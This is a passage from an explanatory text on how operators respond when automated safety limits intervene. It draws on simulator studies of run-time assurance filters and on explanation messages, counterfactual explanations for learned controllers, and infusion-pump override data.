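Designers can decide who may withdraw a constraint, but not how operators will react when one stops them. Operators might be grateful or annoyed, or might not notice. Much of the evidence on these reactions comes from accident reports and from operators' remarks, such as those of the trainee whom Auto GCAS rescued. There are few controlled experiments, and most are small. Records from hospital infusion pumps, whose dose limits work in much the same way, include millions of overrides.

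### An automated pilot with and without run time assurance

In a 2024 experiment at Georgia Tech, 27 people played surveillance analysts in a simulated aircraft flown by an automated pilot. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, wanted to know how people who aren't pilots would work with such a system, and 22 of the 27 had no flight experience. The participants had to identify ships while keeping the aircraft out of range of armed ones, which damaged it. They could click on a map to send the aircraft to a point. The automated pilot behaved in one of four ways:

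| Behaviour | What the automated pilot did | How it handled a click |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flew a set search pattern | Flew to the point at once |
| Collaborative | Flew a set search pattern | Treated it as a request; if unable to comply, displayed an alert and carried on |
| Collision avoidance | Steered around armed ships and showed its planned path | Flew to the point, steering around armed ships |
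| Search optimisation | Suggested a better search pattern on request, for the participant to approve | Flew to the point at once |

Only collision avoidance used run time assurance, through an optimising filter based on control barrier functions. Each participant flew with each of the four behaviours twice, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones, in an order chosen to balance out practice and fatigue. After each flight, participants rated their workload and answered one question about the situation. The team also recorded heart rate, clicks, damage and flight time.

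In Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, the team compare the waypoint and collision-avoidance flights:

| Measure | Waypoint | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Damage with 10 ships | Negligible | Negligible |
| Damage with 20 ships | Higher | Low, except when the filter failed |
| Flight time | Shorter | Longer |
| Spread of the middle half of mission scores, 20 ships (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.163 | 0.057 |
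| Correct answers about the situation, 20 ships | 70.3% | 44.4% |
| Where participants looked | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The filter therefore made results better and more predictable when people were busy, but participants apparently knew less about what was going on. That drop is uncertain because the questions differed. With 20 ships, the example question for the waypoint flight was how many red ships appeared, and the one for collision avoidance was which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. With 10 ships, the team found no difference.

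The filter also failed in some of the busier flights, when the danger zones of several ships overlapped and no command satisfied every limit. When BCOOLER had the same problem in the cooling plants, the software returned control to the conventional controller. In the simulator, the automated pilot gave no warning and flew on into the danger zone unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. A warning that collision avoidance had stopped working would have been the most useful message in the experiment. Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute five outlying damage scores to these filter failures, which suggests that the filter failed in at least about a fifth of the 27 flights in that condition.

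Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards, which was reasonable. Most said they would not trust it close to enemy ships in real life. However, participants only filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight flights, so their answers can't show whether they trusted the automated pilot more with run time assurance than without it.

### Refusals without reasons

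The collaborative behaviour frustrated participants the most of the four. In interviews, they said this was mainly because they couldn't see the logic behind the automated pilot's decisions. They also clicked on the map most often with this behaviour, perhaps to repeat requests the pilot had refused, though the difference was only marginally significant.

The behaviours made no significant difference to mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or heart rate variability. The team also found no significant link between mission results and trust, situation awareness or perceived performance. With 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

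Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret the results as supporting their hypothesis that unexplained refusals increase workload and reduce awareness and performance, but their figures support only an increase in frustration. Participants rated their own performance highest with the collaborative behaviour, and with 10 ships they also answered the most questions correctly, so people can evidently do well with a system that annoys them.

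The experiment also had no condition in which the automated pilot refused a request and gave its reason, though the interviews make it plausible that giving a reason would have helped.

### A gentle filter and an abrupt one

*Safety with Agency* (2025) reports a larger experiment, which compared two ways of intervening while 83 people drove a simulated racing car at Silverstone. For ten minutes, one group drove with an optimising filter that changed their steering, throttle and brakes as little as safety required. Another group had a switching filter that took over when the car reached the edge of the safe set, regardless of what the driver was doing. The rest had no filter, though the researchers told everyone they might receive help.

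| | Optimising filter | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time it intervened | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| Failures compared with no filter | Significantly fewer | More than with the optimising filter, but not significantly |
| Drivers' sense of control | Not significantly below driving with no filter | Significantly below the optimising filter |

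People preferred the filter that intervened more often, found the drive smoother with it and were more satisfied. This supports using blended or optimising filters rather than switching ones when a person is at the controls, at least for comfort and acceptance. The switching filter's trustworthiness ratings were not significantly higher than those from the group without a filter, who were rating an assistant that didn't exist.

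With both filters, arrows on the screen showed whether the filter was steering further left or right and braking more or less than the driver. The length of each arrow showed the size of the change. Because both groups saw the arrows, the experiment shows that how a filter intervenes matters, but not whether the arrows helped.

The results also don't carry over directly to an operator who supervises a learned controller. These drivers could feel when the car did something different from what they asked for. The safety pilot on the X-62A doesn't have that cue when a network is flying the aircraft.

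### Four messages about one refused route

An explanation can name the limit, show how close the machine is to it, describe what would have happened without the intervention, or suggest the smallest change that would make the command acceptable. Suppose the drone from the earlier example is flying at 20 m/s when its operator sends it a new route that enters the building site after 30 m. The limit over the site is 5 m/s and the drone brakes at 3 m/s², so the software refuses the route. It could display any of these:

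| What the message explains | Message |
|---|---|
| Which limit the route would break | "Route refused: 5 m/s speed limit over the building site." |
| How close the drone is to the limit | "Slowing to 5 m/s takes 63 m. This route reaches the site in 30 m." |
| What would have happened otherwise | "The drone would have entered the site at 14.8 m/s, even under full braking." |
| The smallest change that would help | "Add at least 33 m to the route before the site." |

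The messages help with different decisions. The name of the limit lets the operator find out who set it and whether anyone may relax it. If several limits clash, the message should name the smallest conflicting set, as with the robot's impossible instructions. The operator can also check the distances, and if the site is plainly 300 m away, the position data must be wrong. The predicted speed matters most to someone considering an override, who has to judge what 14.8 m/s would mean for the people below.

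The message that suggests a change is the most practical, but there may be more than one change to suggest. Instead of taking a 33 m detour, the operator could keep the route and slow the drone to 14.3 m/s before it turns onto it. Which change is smaller depends on whether the operator cares more about time or distance, and the software doesn't have that preference unless someone has entered it.

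An optimising filter already calculates the smallest change to a single command, so displaying that change takes little extra work. The arrows in the racing simulator did roughly this. Finding the smallest change to a series of decisions is harder.

### Counterfactual explanations for learned controllers

A counterfactual explanation describes how a different action would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) presents a way to generate these explanations for controllers that choose quantities, such as an insulin dose, rather than picking from a short list of actions. The method takes a record of what the controller did and searches for another series of actions from the same starting point that earns a higher reward and differs as little as possible from the original.

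They measure the difference by adding up the relative change at each step:

D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

Here a is the original action, a′ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The same change in dose counts for more when the original dose is smaller. If we ignore δ, cutting a dose from 0.05 to 0.04 units adds 0.2 to the total, while raising one from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.5.

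The alternatives come from a second network, trained on the ordinary reward minus a penalty proportional to D. In one simulated hour of a diabetes patient's treatment, the original doses earned a reward of 12.8. The best alternative shown earned 13.7 and differed from the original doses by a total of 1.13. It also met a requested constraint to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

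Such constraints can make alternatives harder to find. In a simulated moon landing, the method found an improvement for 81% of the recorded flights when it could change any action, but for only 31% when the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds. Rerunning the original controller produced an improvement for 61%, because its actions varied between runs.

A higher reward isn't the same as obeying a limit. An alternative might earn more on average and still break a safety rule that the original broke. In *Safety Monitor and Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Enabled CPS*, his or her later dissertation, 

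Dong (2025) deals with this by building temporal-logic requirements into the reward, so that the alternatives stay consistent with the safety rules.

Dong and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions. The method also requires training a network on recorded runs, so it suits a review after the event better than a message during it.

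### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people choose the right remedy after a robot arm failed to pick up an object. An action-based explanation gave only the step that failed, e.g. "I could not pick up the cup." A context-based explanation added the circumstances, e.g. "I could not pick up the cup because another object is in the way." People without expertise chose the right remedy significantly more often with the context-based explanation than with the action-based one or no explanation.

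This suggests that an operator who finds the cart stopped in an aisle needs more than "stopped by safety system". The operator can already see that the cart has stopped, but "obstacle detected 0.4 m ahead, left side" shows the operator where to look.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) describes a careful way to test such messages, using 30 simulated failures. Participants first watched the robot succeed, then tried to diagnose some failures without help, and finally diagnosed 12 more with one type of explanation or none. The researchers used the unaided round to measure how much each person already understood, so they could assess improvement rather than general ability.

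Ratings of trust and satisfaction are a poor substitute for this. In an online study described in *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more and were more satisfied when it repaired a problem by itself and explained what it had done than when it did nothing. But participants often blamed outside circumstances for the problem, such as a user who had given too little information. An explanation that shifts the blame could raise trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it, and operators are worse off trusting a faulty monitor than doubting it.

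### What information costs a busy pilot

More information may also distract people. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) asked 24 US Army aviators to watch lights, answer radio calls, track a target and manage fuel, all at once, on a desktop simulator. When the estimated workload was too high, automation could take over a task. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds that triggered a handover. Independently of the panel, the automation either suggested each handover or carried it out without asking.

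The team conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and they recommend showing such details only in selected phases or on demand. Their averages are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. With the panel visible, the aviators' pupils were less dilated, which normally indicates less effort, and their multitasking scores were higher. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed. The panel did not significantly increase trust. Offering details on demand is sensible, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

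The result for handovers is clearer. When the aviators approved each one, they scored 82% to 85% on questions about what was going on, compared with 57% to 70% when the automation acted without their approval. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, since one question was about which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember a switch they pressed themselves. Still, operators need to know which tasks are automated.

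When a machine has only half a second left to act, the system must enforce a hard limit without waiting for approval. It can ask the operator first only if the machine can safely wait, or if the designers set an earlier soft limit that leaves time for an answer.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), from the University of Iowa, examined how pilots divide their attention. Participants in a fighter cockpit carried out other combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. A system for calibrating the pilots' attention raised their task performance and trust and lowered their workload. But the agents only simulated control, so the experiment is weak evidence of how pilots would respond to a real intervention. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify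 it.

### How infusion pumps limit doses

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse programs. A "smart" pump checks that rate against a drug library, which holds the hospital's limits for each drug in each clinical area. The area works like an operating mode, because the same dose may be routine in intensive care but dangerous on an ordinary ward.

A nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but a hard limit blocks the infusion until the nurse changes the dose or cancels. Most pumps also have a basic mode that doesn't use the drug library, so the hard limits apply only when the nurse uses the library.

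Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. The pumps also gave an alert when a nurse changed the rate by a large step:

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions using the library | Share that nurses overrode | Alerts followed by reprogramming |
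|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Hard limits produced the fewest alerts but 68% of the reprogramming. The figure mostly shows that people change a dose when they have no other way to proceed within the library. It is not strong evidence for hard limits, because Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit alert as a "good catch", whether or not the original dose would have harmed anyone.

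The soft limits look less effective, but the more than 80,000 changes nurses made after soft alerts may have prevented some serious errors. However, nurses saw about 15 soft-limit alerts for each one that changed what they did.

### Were the overrides mistakes?

Nurses can have a high override rate without being careless, because many drugs need gradual adjustment and a nurse who raises a dose as planned may trigger the same alert repeatedly. Souza and colleagues had no information about the patients, so they could not judge which overrides were appropriate.

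The closest evidence concerns alerts that doctors see when they prescribe drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 82% to 96.8% of dose alerts. Reviewers judged 43.9% to 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. The range is wide partly because hospitals have different rules and patients, so it can't be used to estimate a figure for pumps.

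In one intensive care study, summarised by the medical insurer CRICO, about four in five overrides were appropriate, so blocking every override would have obstructed about four sound decisions for each poor one. But the inappropriate overrides were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. If that means six times the risk, allowing every override let through an inappropriate fifth that accounted for about 60% of such cases.

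### What hard limits prevent and obstruct

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined three years of records from an intensive care unit for newborns. Nurses overrode 79% of alerts for exceeding a soft maximum. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed a maximum dose, some by a factor of more than 20. A misplaced decimal point could easily cause an error of that size, which newborns are poorly able to tolerate.

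The team reviewed 20 of the 160 in detail. Fifteen were true discrepancies, and the other five may have been attempts to prime the pump (fill its tubing with the drug) quickly. Nurses explained that when a patient needed the drug urgently, they sometimes programmed two to four times the dose so that priming took 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. With only 20 cases reviewed, the share of true discrepancies could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

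In those five cases, the limit may have been appropriate for giving a patient the drug but not for priming the pump. A priming mode with its own limits might serve the nurses better than a higher maximum for everyone, as long as the pump reliably left that mode before the drug reached the patient.

*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) compared records from five hospitals before and after they added hard upper limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of alerts that led to a change rose from 23.0% to 37.3%, and the average excess over the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%. Part of this change is automatic, since a hard limit blocks the largest overrides. The study does not show whether any patient needed a dose that the new limits blocked.

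Dose limits also miss most errors that look normal, because a dose can be within the limits for a drug and still be twice what the doctor ordered. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that a smart pump without a link to the prescription would have prevented only one of these errors.

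People can also avoid the limits altogether, so a strict limit that is easy to bypass may be less safe than a looser one that people leave on. In the newborn unit, nurses ran 13% of infusions in basic mode, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they used. AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US patient-safety service, summarises a study in which nurses at three health systems liked smart pumps but worked around them, more often because of time pressure or poor training than because of the technology. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63* gives the example of a nurse who enters the wrong flow rate outside the library and seriously injures a patient.

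### Explaining before, during or after

Infusion pumps are unusually well suited to explaining an intervention as it happens. The infusion is on hold until the nurse responds, the message appears on the device in front of them, and the nurse often has information about the patient that the pump lacks. Nurses still overrode most soft alerts, though, and unlimited time to respond doesn't make an alert useful if it usually tells them something they already know.

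Operators of many machines have far less time. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the operator took control three seconds after Uber's system warned that it was disengaging. The trainee's F-16 was about three seconds from impact when Auto GCAS acted. In such cases, a message during the event can at most tell the operator who is in control and whether to keep their hands off. A message such as "Ground avoidance active" would be enough. The four messages about the drone's route suit decisions that can wait, such as approving a new plan or restarting a stopped cart.

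Ship supervisors may have more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a small study of what they need between an alert and an override. Participants watched over a vessel from a remote operations centre and talked through their thinking. The study had only five sessions, which was enough to suggest ideas for a display but not to compare displays.

If operators will have no time to read an explanation when a limit acts, they need it beforehand. Training can cover limits that act in the last two seconds, like the one that weakened US Airways flight 1549's flare as it landed on the Hudson. A display of the remaining margin can warn operators before a limit acts, and it should also show when a protection is unavailable. The crew of Qantas flight 72 could not have learned from either that a sensor reading was false, so early explanations can't replace a record of what the monitor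 measured.

That record is most useful later, when someone has time to look for patterns. *Optimizing smart pump technology by increasing critical safety alerts* (2015) describes how a US hospital system plotted its pump alerts and used the charts to cut those that were clinically irrelevant. In the newborn unit, one patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in one month. Adjusting the limits for that patient might have spared the nurses hundreds of interruptions, but changing them for everyone because of that month would have been a mistake.

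Logs rarely contain the reason for an override. Melton and colleagues saw in the pump records that nurses had programmed several times the normal dose, but learned only by talking to the nurses that the reason was a rush to prime the pumps.
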